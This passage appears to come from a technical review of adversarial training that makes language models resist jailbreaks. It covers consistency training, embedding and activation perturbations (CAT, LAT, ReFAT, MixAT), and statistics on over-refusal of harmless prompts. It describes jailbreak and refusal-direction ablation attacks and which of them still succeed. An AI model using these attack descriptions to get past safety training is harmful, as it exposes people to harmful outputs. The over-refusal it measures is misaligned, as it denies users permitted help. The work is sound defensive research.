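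Another option, proposed by Mazeika and colleagues, is to replace the away term with the loss $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful answer. This loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient fades as $p$ approaches zero, so in theory it should do less damage. But when Xhonneux and colleagues tried it, they couldn't find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful.

### Two forms of the retain term

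The retain term can use cross-entropy or KL divergence. With cross-entropy, it is ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set:

$$R_{\text{CE}}=-\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

*MIXAT* uses this form with UltraChat200k, a public set of conversations. KL divergence instead compares the model with the starting model, whose weights are $\theta_0$:

$$R_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb E_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

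This is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability.

Suppose the starting model, partway through a harmless answer, gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.3, and the text in the retain set has "a". Before training, the cross-entropy is 1.20 and the KL divergence from the starting model is zero. If training swaps the two probabilities, the cross-entropy falls to 0.51 and the KL divergence rises to 0.21. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore moves the model toward the retain set's wording, even where its own was just as good, while minimizing KL divergence keeps it close to the starting model. KL divergence requires the starting model's probabilities during training, which are easy to get with a low-rank adapter by switching the adapter off.

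Hu and colleagues switched to KL divergence after preliminary tests suggested that it gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness. They also used it when they reran continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, on Llama-3-8B. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 63.8% to 63.7%. *MIXAT* reports that CAT with cross-entropy lowered the same model's score from 60.8% to 58.0%, though other settings differed too. A retain term can evidently preserve knowledge without preventing over-refusal, since even with KL divergence the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4%.

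*MIXAT* also tests two versions of latent adversarial training (LAT), a related method, which appear to differ in this term. On Zephyr-7B, the KL version scored 55.4% on MMLU, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. The cross-entropy version lowered that rate to 52.5%, but scored 22.9% on MMLU, slightly worse than guessing. The team had trouble tuning LAT on this model, so these results are weak evidence of which form of the term is better.

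### Where the safe answer comes from

The safe answer can be the same for every prompt, as in Xhonneux et al. and *MIXAT*, which always use "Sorry, I can't do that." This takes no effort to produce and can't contain anything harmful. But a model trained on it learns to refuse curtly even where a person would expect an explanation or the address of a helpline. Because the answer never changes, the model can also learn it without learning what was wrong with the request. *MIXAT* doesn't compare this refusal with other safe answers, so its effect on over-refusal is unknown.

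Another model can write the answers instead. Samvelyan and colleagues, for example, used refusals from the larger Llama 2-chat 70B. Developers can also sample several answers to each adversarial prompt from the model they are about to train, and keep those that a judge labels safe. These answers are in the model's own style, so training on them should change little besides how often the model refuses.

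Sampling works worst on the most important prompts, those the model rarely answers safely. If the model answers a prompt safely 5% of the time, 16 samples have a 56% chance of including a safe answer. At 0.5%, the chance is only 8%, and the developers will probably have to drop the prompt or find a safe answer elsewhere.

Judge errors also matter more here than in testing. Suppose developers draw 1,000 answers to prompts that succeed 95% of the time, so 950 are harmful and 50 are safe. Llama-3-70B, the most accurate judge in the tests by Chao and colleagues, missed 5.5% of harmful answers and flagged 11.6% of harmless ones. At those rates it would pass about 52 harmful answers and 44 safe ones, so more than half of the answers kept for training would be harmful. If a second judge had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, requiring both to agree that an answer is safe would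 leave about 3 harmful answers and 39 safe ones. In practice, the two judges would probably make some of the same mistakes.

### Consistency training

Most of these problems disappear if the model answers the plain request instead. Models already refuse most plain harmful requests, so a safe answer is easy to get. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used this idea to train Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has four steps:

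1. Take harmful requests from HarmBench and make several adversarial prompts from each, for example by adding role play or hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones.
2. Have the model answer both the plain request and the adversarial prompts.
3. Keep the pairs in which the model refuses the plain request but answers the adversarial prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model for one pass through the data to give its answer to the plain request when it sees the adversarial prompt.

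This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. To save memory, the team updated only the weights in the attention layers.

They compared BCT with three alternatives. One was ordinary fine-tuning on refusals from the previous generation of models. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The third, activation consistency training (ACT), doesn't train on answers at all. It penalises differences between the model's internal activations on the adversarial prompt and on the plain request, over the tokens that both prompts end with. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

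| Training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildguardTest | XSTest harmless questions answered | WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

ClearHarm is a set of harmful requests, to which the team applied jailbreaks. The WildguardTest prompts are jailbreak attempts that people have labelled. Some of the jailbreaks used in testing also appeared in training, so these attack success rates (ASRs) partly measure how the model handles jailbreaks it was trained on.

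BCT made Gemini much harder to jailbreak, but it also made the model refuse more than a quarter of the harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. That test used 105 prompts, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, far too small to explain the drop in helpfulness. Part of this drop came from how Irpan and colleagues chose the final model. They ranked training runs by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some runs they passed over lost less helpfulness but gained less safety.

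Irpan's team expected fresh answers to work better than old ones, since an older model may be less capable or follow outdated rules. Fresh answers did give slightly higher MMLU scores on all three models tested, by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. But on the smaller Gemma 3 model, with 4 billion weights, the ASR on ClearHarm was 33.7% after BCT and 3.9% after training on Gemma 2's refusals. Gemma 2 was already more prone to refuse harmless questions, so its refusals may have been firmer.

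Consistency training can also spread only behaviour the model already has. If the model complies with a plain harmful request, training on that answer would teach it to comply with the disguised versions too, so the team filtered out such requests. Developers still need another source of safe answers for the requests the team removed.

### Refusing partway through an answer

In all the training data described so far, the refusal comes at the start of the answer. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) calls this refusal position bias. In Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3 models, 99.5% of refusals began within the first five tokens. A model trained this way has to decide whether to refuse before it has written anything, and an attack that gets it past the first few tokens will probably get the rest of the answer.

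Yuan and colleagues therefore train the model to stop partway. Each example consists of a harmful request $q$, a safe answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid q,\hat y_{<k})\big]-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat y|}\log p_\theta(\text{“sorry”}\mid q,\hat y_{<t})\Big]$$

In the first part, the model sees the request and the start of the harmful answer, cut at a random length $k$, and learns to continue with the safe answer. It isn't trained to write the harmful text. Each example teaches one switch from harmful text to refusal. The second part adds a switch at every position in the harmful answer by training the model to predict "sorry" as the next token.

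The second part has much the same effect as the away term. Raising the probability of "sorry" takes probability from the next harmful token, but the loss can't fall below zero, so the second part doesn't need a cut-off.

Yuan's team tested this on Llama-3-70B without instruction tuning. They trained it on 3,000 harmful requests, with safe answers from GPT-3.5 and harmful ones from a Llama-3 model fine-tuned to comply, plus 60,000 ordinary examples. For comparison, they trained another copy conventionally, on the same ordinary examples and 6,000 pairs of harmful requests and refusals. The average attack success rate (ASR) across six attacks was 8.8% with the new method and 70.6% with conventional training. The largest gain was against an attack that removes the chat formatting so that the model treats the request as text to continue, where ASR was 4.0%, compared with 95.0% for conventional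 training. PAIR, which rewrites the request itself, succeeded 24% of the time with the new method and 76% with conventional training.

These gains came from training on plain requests, without any adversarial prompts. The method should combine well with adversarial prompts. Irpan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a version in which the model's answer to the plain request begins at a random point in its answer to the jailbreak. The effect on over-refusal is also uncertain, because none of the tests of mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness contains harmless requests that look harmful. Average scores on these tests fell slightly, from 81.9 to 81.4.

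### Harmless prompts in the style of a jailbreak

Training on any of these safe answers can make the model refuse harmless requests if every jailbreak-like prompt in the training data is paired with a refusal. A role-play framing then predicts a refusal perfectly, so the model can lower its loss by refusing role play regardless of the request. An ordinary retain set does little to correct this, because few of its prompts look like jailbreaks.

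R2D2 had a similar problem, even though its training included a retain set of ordinary conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests, such as a simple instruction to tell a story, in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's behaviours. R2D2 complied with only 30% of them in *MIXAT*'s tests. Xhonneux's team concluded that the model had overfitted to the grammar of the harmful requests. Earlier tests missed this because they used the model's chat formatting when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness.

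The remedy is to add benign prompts with adversarial framing, like those in WildJailbreak, and pair them with helpful answers. The framing then appears with both refusals and helpful answers, so the model has to use the content of the request to decide which to give. Irpan and colleagues left such prompts out to compare methods in isolation, and expected that adding them would reduce the over-refusal they found.

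Consistency training could also supply the helpful answers. The model would answer a plain harmless request, then learn to give the same answer when the request is rewritten to look like a jailbreak. A KL retain term on these rewritten prompts is simpler, but it works only if the starting model already answers them. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98.1% of such prompts in WildJailbreak, so its behaviour would be worth preserving. If the starting model is overcautious, the KL term would preserve its over-refusal.

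### Learning from preferences and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest way to train on these examples, uses only the safe answer. Preference methods use both answers and train the model to favour the safe one. DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid\hat x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid\hat x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid\hat x)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid\hat x)}\right]\right)$$

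where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression in square brackets is the margin, which measures how much the model has shifted towards the safe answer since training began. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss level off at a smaller margin. This is roughly the toward and away terms combined, but the pressure fades as the margin grows.

However, the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Suppose the refusal's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the harmful answer's from 0.60 to 0.001. The margin rises from 0 to 5.7, which lowers the loss, but the model now refuses half as often and most of the probability is on answers that nobody checked.

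Xhonneux and colleagues adapted a variant of DPO that penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$, so overshooting the target also raises the loss. They argue that this implicitly keeps the model close to the starting model, so they leave out the retain set. But the preference data contains only harmful requests, so the loss doesn't directly measure how the model's responses to harmless ones change.

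In the tests by Irpan and colleagues, DPO often reduced the attack success rate at least as much as BCT, but it usually reduced helpfulness more. Both methods used the model's answer to the plain request as the safe answer. DPO also used the model's answer to the jailbreak as the one to avoid, and this extra push away from harmful answers may explain the greater loss of helpfulness.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target answer, because the reward applies to answers the model generates. This lets the model find safe answers that no one wrote in advance, such as a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous part. But the reward has to penalise refusals of harmless prompts as well as harmful answers, or refusing everything will score best. Training also needs new answers and judgements throughout, and the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

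### Six objectives on ordinary data

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives using low-rank adapters. However, they trained the models on ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics (GSM8K) and legal reasoning, and measured how vulnerable the models became to five jailbreaks. The table gives average ASRs for Llama-3.1-8B across training runs of different lengths. The last column averages the results on engineering, legal and cybersecurity data.

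| Objective | How it works | ASR, GSM8K | ASR, other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | imitates the correct answer | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| DPO | favours the better of two answers | 9.1% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | combines imitation with a preference term | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | adds a label such as "safe" to each prompt | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some prompts | 10.1% | 11.8% |
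| KL-regularised fine-tuning | keeps the model close to the starting model | 11.5% | 11.6% |

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the objectives performed similarly in short runs, but that supervised fine-tuning and DPO became the most vulnerable in longer ones. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the model trained with ORPO had an ASR of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems, while the model trained with inoculation prompting had an ASR of 9.3% and solved 73.5%.

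The averages support this ranking much less strongly. On mathematics, KL regularisation has the highest ASR and supervised fine-tuning the second lowest, although the text describes KL regularisation as protective. On the other data, the differences are well within the margins of error. Averaging over short and long runs could hide a late divergence, but the clearest evidence of this comes from one jailbreak on one dataset. The printed KL formula also subtracts the penalty instead of adding it, which would reward the model for drifting from the starting model. This may only be a misprint.

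The ranking doesn't carry over directly to refusal training. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary tasks gave the model no information about safety, whereas DPO and ORPO also used unsafe answers as examples to avoid. In refusal training, supervised fine-tuning also teaches safety, because every refusal is an example of safe behavior, so ORPO's apparent advantage could shrink or disappear.

The study is more relevant to the retain set, which is itself ordinary data. Imitating harmless conversations could gradually weaken the refusals that the other two terms train, especially in long runs. Refusal training is long enough for this to matter. Hu and colleagues trained on 1,600 adversarial prompts six times with a limit of 128 tokens per example, which is up to 1.2 million tokens, excluding the harmless data.

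## Adding perturbations to embeddings and activations

Generating new text prompts at every training step would keep the attacks up to date but is slow, because text can't change gradually. GCG, for example, runs the model on hundreds of candidate prompts to choose each token swap.

Embedding perturbations avoid this search. A model replaces each token in the prompt with an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers. These numbers can change by any amount, so the gradient shows how to adjust all of them at once. The altered vectors generally don't match any token, so nobody could type them into a chat window. Training on them therefore helps only if the resistance the model learns also works against text attacks.

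### One training step

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, uses the same three-term loss as R2D2 but replaces the GCG suffix with an embedding perturbation. For a harmful request $x$ with harmful answer $\hat y$, a training step goes as follows:

1. The program converts the request's $n$ tokens to embeddings and adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each one.
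2. With the weights fixed, it moves every number in the perturbation by a small step $\alpha$, in whichever direction makes the harmful answer more likely:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

3. It shortens any $\delta_i$ whose length exceeds a limit $\epsilon$.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken ten gradient steps.
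5. With the perturbation now fixed, it computes the away and toward terms on the perturbed request and the retain term on ordinary conversations, then updates the low-rank adapter.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, with $\alpha=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and the harmful answer became more likely as the first number rose and the second fell. After one step the perturbation is (0.05, −0.05), with length 0.071. A second step makes it (0.10, −0.10), with length 0.141, so the program scales it back to length 0.1, which gives (0.071, −0.071). Later steps can change the perturbation's direction but can't make it longer than 0.1.

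The program computes a new perturbation for each harmful request at each training step, so the attack adapts as the model changes. It does not perturb harmless conversations, which make up seven in eight training examples. The finished model runs without perturbations.

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the perturbed request close to the original. Xhonneux and colleagues scaled it to the average length of each model's embeddings, with a factor of 0.05 for Mistral-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. The effect of the limit is unclear because the main text of their paper associates a larger limit with more robustness and less usefulness, while the appendix describes the opposite. Hu and colleagues removed the limit and controlled the attack's strength only through the number of steps.

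### What it saves and how well it carries over

R2D2 takes about 2,570 passes through the model to update a GCG prompt, while CAT takes 20 to compute a perturbation. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues counted 165.6 million passes for R2D2, about 700 times CAT's 234,000. The ratio they emphasise, 299, is for a version of CAT that uses a preference loss. The difference in computing time is much smaller, because a GPU can test many GCG candidates in parallel. *MIXAT* lists training times of 128 GPU-hours on A100s for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT.

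The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) before and after CAT, as Xhonneux and colleagues measured them on 40 HarmBench requests.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 75.0% → 5.0% | 60.0% → 0% | 87.5% → 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 77.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 70.0% → 5.0% | 12.5% → 5.0% | 27.5% → 15.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25.0% → 5.0% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40.0% → 40.0% |

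Resistance to perturbations clearly carried over to GCG on all four models, but much less reliably to PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. Even the good result on Zephyr-7B may have been partly luck. *MIXAT* reports that three runs of PAIR against the released CAT version of that model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests.

The perturbations seem to matter, because fine-tuning Gemma 2B with the preference version of CAT but without perturbations made it only 2.5 percentage points less vulnerable to GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which take less compute, could be used in place of GCG. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would have with only four data points, and CAT's protection carries over better to GCG than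 to other attacks.

CAT also increased over-refusal. With its chat formatting switched on, the original Zephyr-7B refused none of 5,700 harmless MMLU exam questions, while the CAT version refused 217 and R2D2 refused 308. Few MMLU questions look dangerous, so refusal rates are higher on tests designed to provoke wrong refusals. In *MIXAT*'s tests, the released CAT model answered only 50.8% of XSTest's harmless questions.

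### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds the same kind of perturbation deeper in the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed the residual stream, the vector of activations for each token that every layer reads and adds to. They reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features, so an attack there might reach the mechanisms behind a harmful answer more directly than changes to individual words.

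Write the model as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ turns the prompt into activations at some layer and $g$ turns these into an answer. The attack looks for

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big)$$

which is the perturbation that makes the harmful answer $\hat y$ most likely. The training step then updates the weights so that the model refuses despite it. Earlier versions of LAT used an untargeted attack, which only made the safe answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this worked about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

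On Llama-2-7B they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, because perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. Each layer had its own limit. They perturbed only the prompt tokens because the attack is optimized to produce the harmful answer, while the model is trained to give the safe one, and a perturbation fitted to the tokens of one answer would make no sense on the other.

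The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. Refusal training here means training with the toward, away and retain terms on plain requests. Prefilling is an attack that writes the first words of the harmful answer for the model.

| Measure | Starting model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ASR, PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
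| ASR, prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| ASR, GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Relative compute | none | 1 | 9 |

Refusal training on plain requests accounts for much of the improvement, though not against PAIR. Adding perturbations lowered the ASR further on all three attacks, but took nine times the compute and caused a small loss of knowledge. The last model was trained with both embedding and activation perturbations, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the activation perturbations helped. For Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a version with only embedding perturbations, and the version with both was the most robust on average.

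The harmless requests in this test were too easy. GPT-4 had written them in the style of the harmful ones, and the model answered nearly all of them. *MIXAT* reports that the released Llama-3-8B model answered 63.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, while the starting model answered 98.0%. The *MIXAT* team also failed to reproduce the released model's robustness. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests with the released model and on 67.5% with a model the team trained from the public code.

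### Removing the refusal feature

CAT and LAT both use gradients to search for a damaging perturbation. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) instead uses a perturbation already known to be damaging. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that chat models tend to represent whether to refuse along a single direction in the residual stream. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) train the model to refuse even when that direction is removed from its activations.

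They estimate the direction at each layer by averaging the activations of harmful prompts at the last token, and subtracting the average for harmless ones:

$$r=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}h(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}h(x),\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

Removing the feature from an activation $h$ means replacing the part of $h$ that lies along $\hat r$ with its average value on harmless prompts, $\bar r$:

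$$h'=h-\hat r\hat r^{\top}h+\bar r$$

Suppose each activation had two numbers, with averages of (1, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The feature is then the second number. Removing it from a harmful prompt at (3, 5.5) gives (3, 1), which changes the second number to the harmless average and leaves the first alone. Setting the second number to zero instead would give it a value that few real prompts have, and in early experiments this badly damaged the model's performance.

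Yu and colleagues argue that text jailbreaks work in much the same way. They applied GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates to 400 HarmBench requests on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 7B. On all three models, successful attacks moved the activations away from the refusal direction far more than chance would predict. But on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B the cosine similarity stayed below 0.6, so most of each shift was in other directions. Their second experiment gives much stronger support, because nearly all the successful jailbreaks stopped working when they restored the refusal feature to its usual value for harmful requests while the model read the prompt.

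ReFAT samples harmful and harmless instructions for each batch, recomputes the feature from the current activations, and removes it from every harmful instruction. The model learns to refuse without the feature, so it has to detect harm from other signs. ReFAT takes less compute than CAT or LAT because it needs no inner loop of gradient steps. Yu and colleagues report that it consistently lowered the success rates of several attacks on all three models and preserved general abilities such as question answering.

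They also claim that removing the feature approximates the worst possible perturbation. To test this, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length for each prompt. This is a weak test because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all random directions have little to do with refusal. A gradient search would probably find much more damaging ones. The restoration experiment is the main evidence for ReFAT.

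A model could also learn to refuse along a new direction, which an attacker with access to the weights could then remove. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested this attack on Llama-2-7B with other kinds of training. They computed each version's own refusal direction, removed it, and asked 520 harmful questions:

| Training | Requests still refused | Share of variation in two main directions |
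|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 20.4% | 54% |
| With embedding perturbations | 38.1% | 49% |
| With activation perturbations at layer 4 | 16.9% | 74% |

The last column measures how much of the difference between harmful and harmless activations lies along two directions. Abbas and colleagues expected activation perturbations to spread refusal over more directions, but the perturbations concentrated it instead. They conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to this attack than its original training did, but that difference is within the margin of error. The advantage of embedding perturbations is well outside that margin. So perturbing deeper layers doesn't necessarily produce a stronger defence, at least with untargeted LAT on one old model.

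### Simulating jailbroken activations

A single refusal direction covers only part of what jailbreaks do, and learning from known jailbreaks may not cover much more. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with AlphaSteer, an existing defence that adjusts a model's activations while it runs. When they trained it on GCG prompts alone, AutoDAN succeeded 35.8% of the time and PAIR 38.5%. Adding AutoDAN prompts to the training data cut AutoDAN's success rate to 1.9%, but PAIR's was still 37.5%. The average success rate of attacks missing from the training data stayed near 30% as they added more attack types.

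Their alternative generates activations that resemble jailbroken ones without using any jailbreaks. It starts with the activations of plain harmful requests that the model refuses, and adds a vector at an early layer:

$$h_{\text{adv}}=h_{\text{refused}}+R\,v$$

Here $R$ is a fixed size and $v$ is one of a set of learned directions. The program searches for directions that cause large changes at a later layer, consistently across prompts, and penalises those that are too similar. Of 128 directions learned on Llama-3-8B, an average of 62 made the model comply with a given harmful request. With 512 directions the average rose to 148, so many different changes to the activations can undo a refusal.

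The defence is a small separate network that scores each of the main model's activations, with higher scores for refusals. While the main model runs, the defence moves the activations a few steps in the direction that raises the score. Training alternates between an inner and an outer step. The inner step searches for directions that lead to activations where the score is nearly flat, because the network can't steer such activations back to refusal. The outer step makes the score steeper there and flattens it around the activations of harmless prompts, so that the model treats harmless prompts as before.

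Chen and colleagues report attack success rates mostly below 5% across three models and six types of jailbreak. The method uses an extra network instead of changing the model's weights, so it adds computation to every answer, and anyone running an open model could leave the network out. The simulated activations could in principle replace the perturbations in adapter training, but it is unclear how well they would work there.

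### Perturbing a reworded prompt

MixAT, the method in *MIXAT*, combines text attacks with embedding perturbations in adapter training. CAT searches only near the plain request, and a full paraphrase is usually much too far away for a small perturbation to reach. MixAT rewords the request first and searches around the result. Its set of allowed attacks is

$$N(x)=\{x'+\delta:\;x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\}$$

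where $\mathcal R(x)$ contains PAP paraphrases of $x$. For each training batch, the program uses reworded requests with probability $\alpha$ and plain ones otherwise, with $\alpha$ normally set to 0.5. It then perturbs the embeddings in either case and applies the usual three-term loss. An analysis of the prompts' embeddings offers some support for this design. Perturbed paraphrases were less similar to the original request than either paraphrases or perturbations alone, and closer to GCG prompts, which the training never used.

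A variant called DualAT separates the two ingredients. It trains on reworded requests without perturbations in some batches and on perturbed plain requests in the others, but never perturbs a reworded request. Comparing it with MixAT shows whether the combination matters or whether the model only needs to see both kinds of attack. The results for Zephyr-7B, with the same short training schedule for every version, were:

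| Training attacks | At-least-one ASR | XSTest harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100% | 98.8% |
| Rewordings alone | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Perturbations alone | 75.0% | 45.6% |
| Both, used separately (DualAT) | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Both, combined (MixAT) | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Training on only rewordings or only perturbations left at least three-quarters of the requests open to some attack, but the weaknesses differed. GCG succeeded on 55% of requests after training on only rewordings, while new paraphrases succeeded on 47.5% after training on only perturbations. Training on both prevented most of the successes of both attacks.

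The gap between DualAT and MixAT in this table is only three of the 40 requests, too small to show that combining the attacks helps. The team got better evidence by repeating the comparison with nine values of $\alpha$, from 0.1 to 0.9. At-least-one ASR averaged 13.9% for MixAT and 37.8% for DualAT, and MixAT did better at every value except 0.7. MixAT also answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless questions on average, 59% compared with 53%, so its robustness didn't come from refusing more.

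MixAT's results also varied less across three separate rounds of attacks. Its at-least-one ASR was 12.5%, 17.5% and 15.0%, compared with 70%, 40% and 55% for the released CAT model, which had a longer training schedule. On a larger set of 240 requests, tested without GCG because it requires so much compute, at least one attack succeeded on 6.7% of requests for MixAT and 56.2% for CAT.

Training on plain harmful requests may cause much of MixAT's over-refusal. When $\alpha$ was 1, so that every harmful training prompt was a perturbed rewording, the model answered 93.6% of XSTest's harmless questions and had an at-least-one ASR of 12.5%, both better than the default. However, this was one training run on a measure that varies greatly between runs, and 7.5% of plain harmful requests succeeded, compared with none at the default setting.

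MixAT costs little more than training on rewordings. The *MIXAT* team estimated these costs for Zephyr-7B:

| Method | Training steps | Time and hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,000 | 16 h on eight A100s | $192.0 |
| CAT | 760 | 6 h 40 min on two A100s | $20.0 |
| MixAT | 300 | 4 h on two A100s | $11.2 |
| Rewordings alone | 300 | 2 h 50 min on two A100s | $8.9 |
| LAT | 100 | 1 h 40 min on one H200 | $8.3 |

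Adding the perturbations to training on rewordings cut at-least-one ASR from 77.5% to 15.0% and cost about $2 more. MixAT cost less than CAT only because it trained for fewer steps. Each step took about 48 seconds with MixAT and 32 seconds with CAT.

### What text prompts achieve without perturbations

Hu and colleagues also centre their perturbations on adversarial text, but they generate the text with a diffusion model. They call the full method distributional adversarial training (DAT). To see what each part contributes, they trained one version of Llama-3-8B on the diffusion prompts without perturbations and another with CAT alone. All versions received the same number of weight updates.

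| Training | ASR, random variation | ASR, new diffusion prompts | At-least-one ASR, five attacks | XSTest harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Diffusion prompts alone | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Perturbations alone (CAT) | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Both (DAT) | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The random variation attack, known as Best-of-N, makes many random changes to a prompt and succeeds if any version gets a harmful answer. It requires no skill and no knowledge of the model. Training on 1,600 diffusion prompts hardly reduced its success rate, although the same training worked well against new diffusion prompts and cut the success rate of plain requests from 33% to 4%. CAT stopped the random variation attack completely but did little against diffusion prompts.

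The two ablations agree closely, even though they used different models, text generators and attacks. In both, training on text taught the model to refuse new prompts from the same generator, but small meaningless changes, whether GCG suffixes or random edits, still bypassed its refusals. Perturbations probably help against such changes because they train the model on a whole region around each prompt. That region doesn't include prompts with very different wording, so training on text is still necessary.

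General caution could explain part of the gain from perturbations, since the models trained on text alone answered more harmless questions in both experiments. But it can't explain most of the gain, because the models trained with perturbations alone were at least as cautious as those trained with the combined methods, and at least one attack still succeeded on 75% of requests in one experiment and 88% in the other.

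Text prompts alone could still be enough, because the two ablations each tested only one generator, and the training text contained neither suffixes nor random edits. Random edits are very easy to produce, so developers could add thousands of them to a text-only training set to test whether the models need perturbations or just more varied text, but neither team did this. Training on the larger WildJailbreak set without perturbations did help against human-written jailbreaks, but that test used a fixed list of prompts, which is much easier to resist than an attacker who keeps varying a prompt until it works.

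## The low-rank adapter and its settings

The low-rank adapters in MixAT, CAT and similar methods have their own settings, such as the rank and which matrices to modify. Researchers often copy these settings from earlier work without testing alternatives.

### What the adapter adds

A weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns turns a vector of $k$ numbers into a vector of $d$ numbers. The adapter replaces it with

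$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ is usually much smaller than $d$ or $k$, and alpha is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. (It has nothing to do with MixAT's mixing probability or the step size in CAT, which use the same symbol.) Training normally starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the starting model at first.

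At rank 1, $A$ is a single row and $B$ a single column. Suppose $A=(1,0,2)$, $B=(3,-1)$ and $\alpha/r=1$. For the input (1, 5, 1), $A$ gives $1+0+2=3$, so the adapter adds three times $B$, or (9, −3), to the output. For the input (2, 5, −1), $A$ gives zero, so the adapter adds nothing. So $A$ determines which inputs the adapter responds to, and $B$ determines what it adds. A rank-1 adapter can add only multiples of one pattern to a matrix's output, while a rank-16 adapter can combine 16.

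The adapter has $r(d+k)$ trainable parameters for each matrix. The table shows this count for Llama-3-8B with rank 16 on the query and value matrices in each attention layer. The value matrix is smaller because each group of four attention heads shares values.

| Matrices | Frozen weights | Adapter weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query, 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |
| Value, 1,024 × 4,096 | 4,194,304 | 81,920 |
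| Both, one layer | 20,971,520 | 212,992 |
| Both, all 32 layers | 671,088,640 | 6,815,744 |
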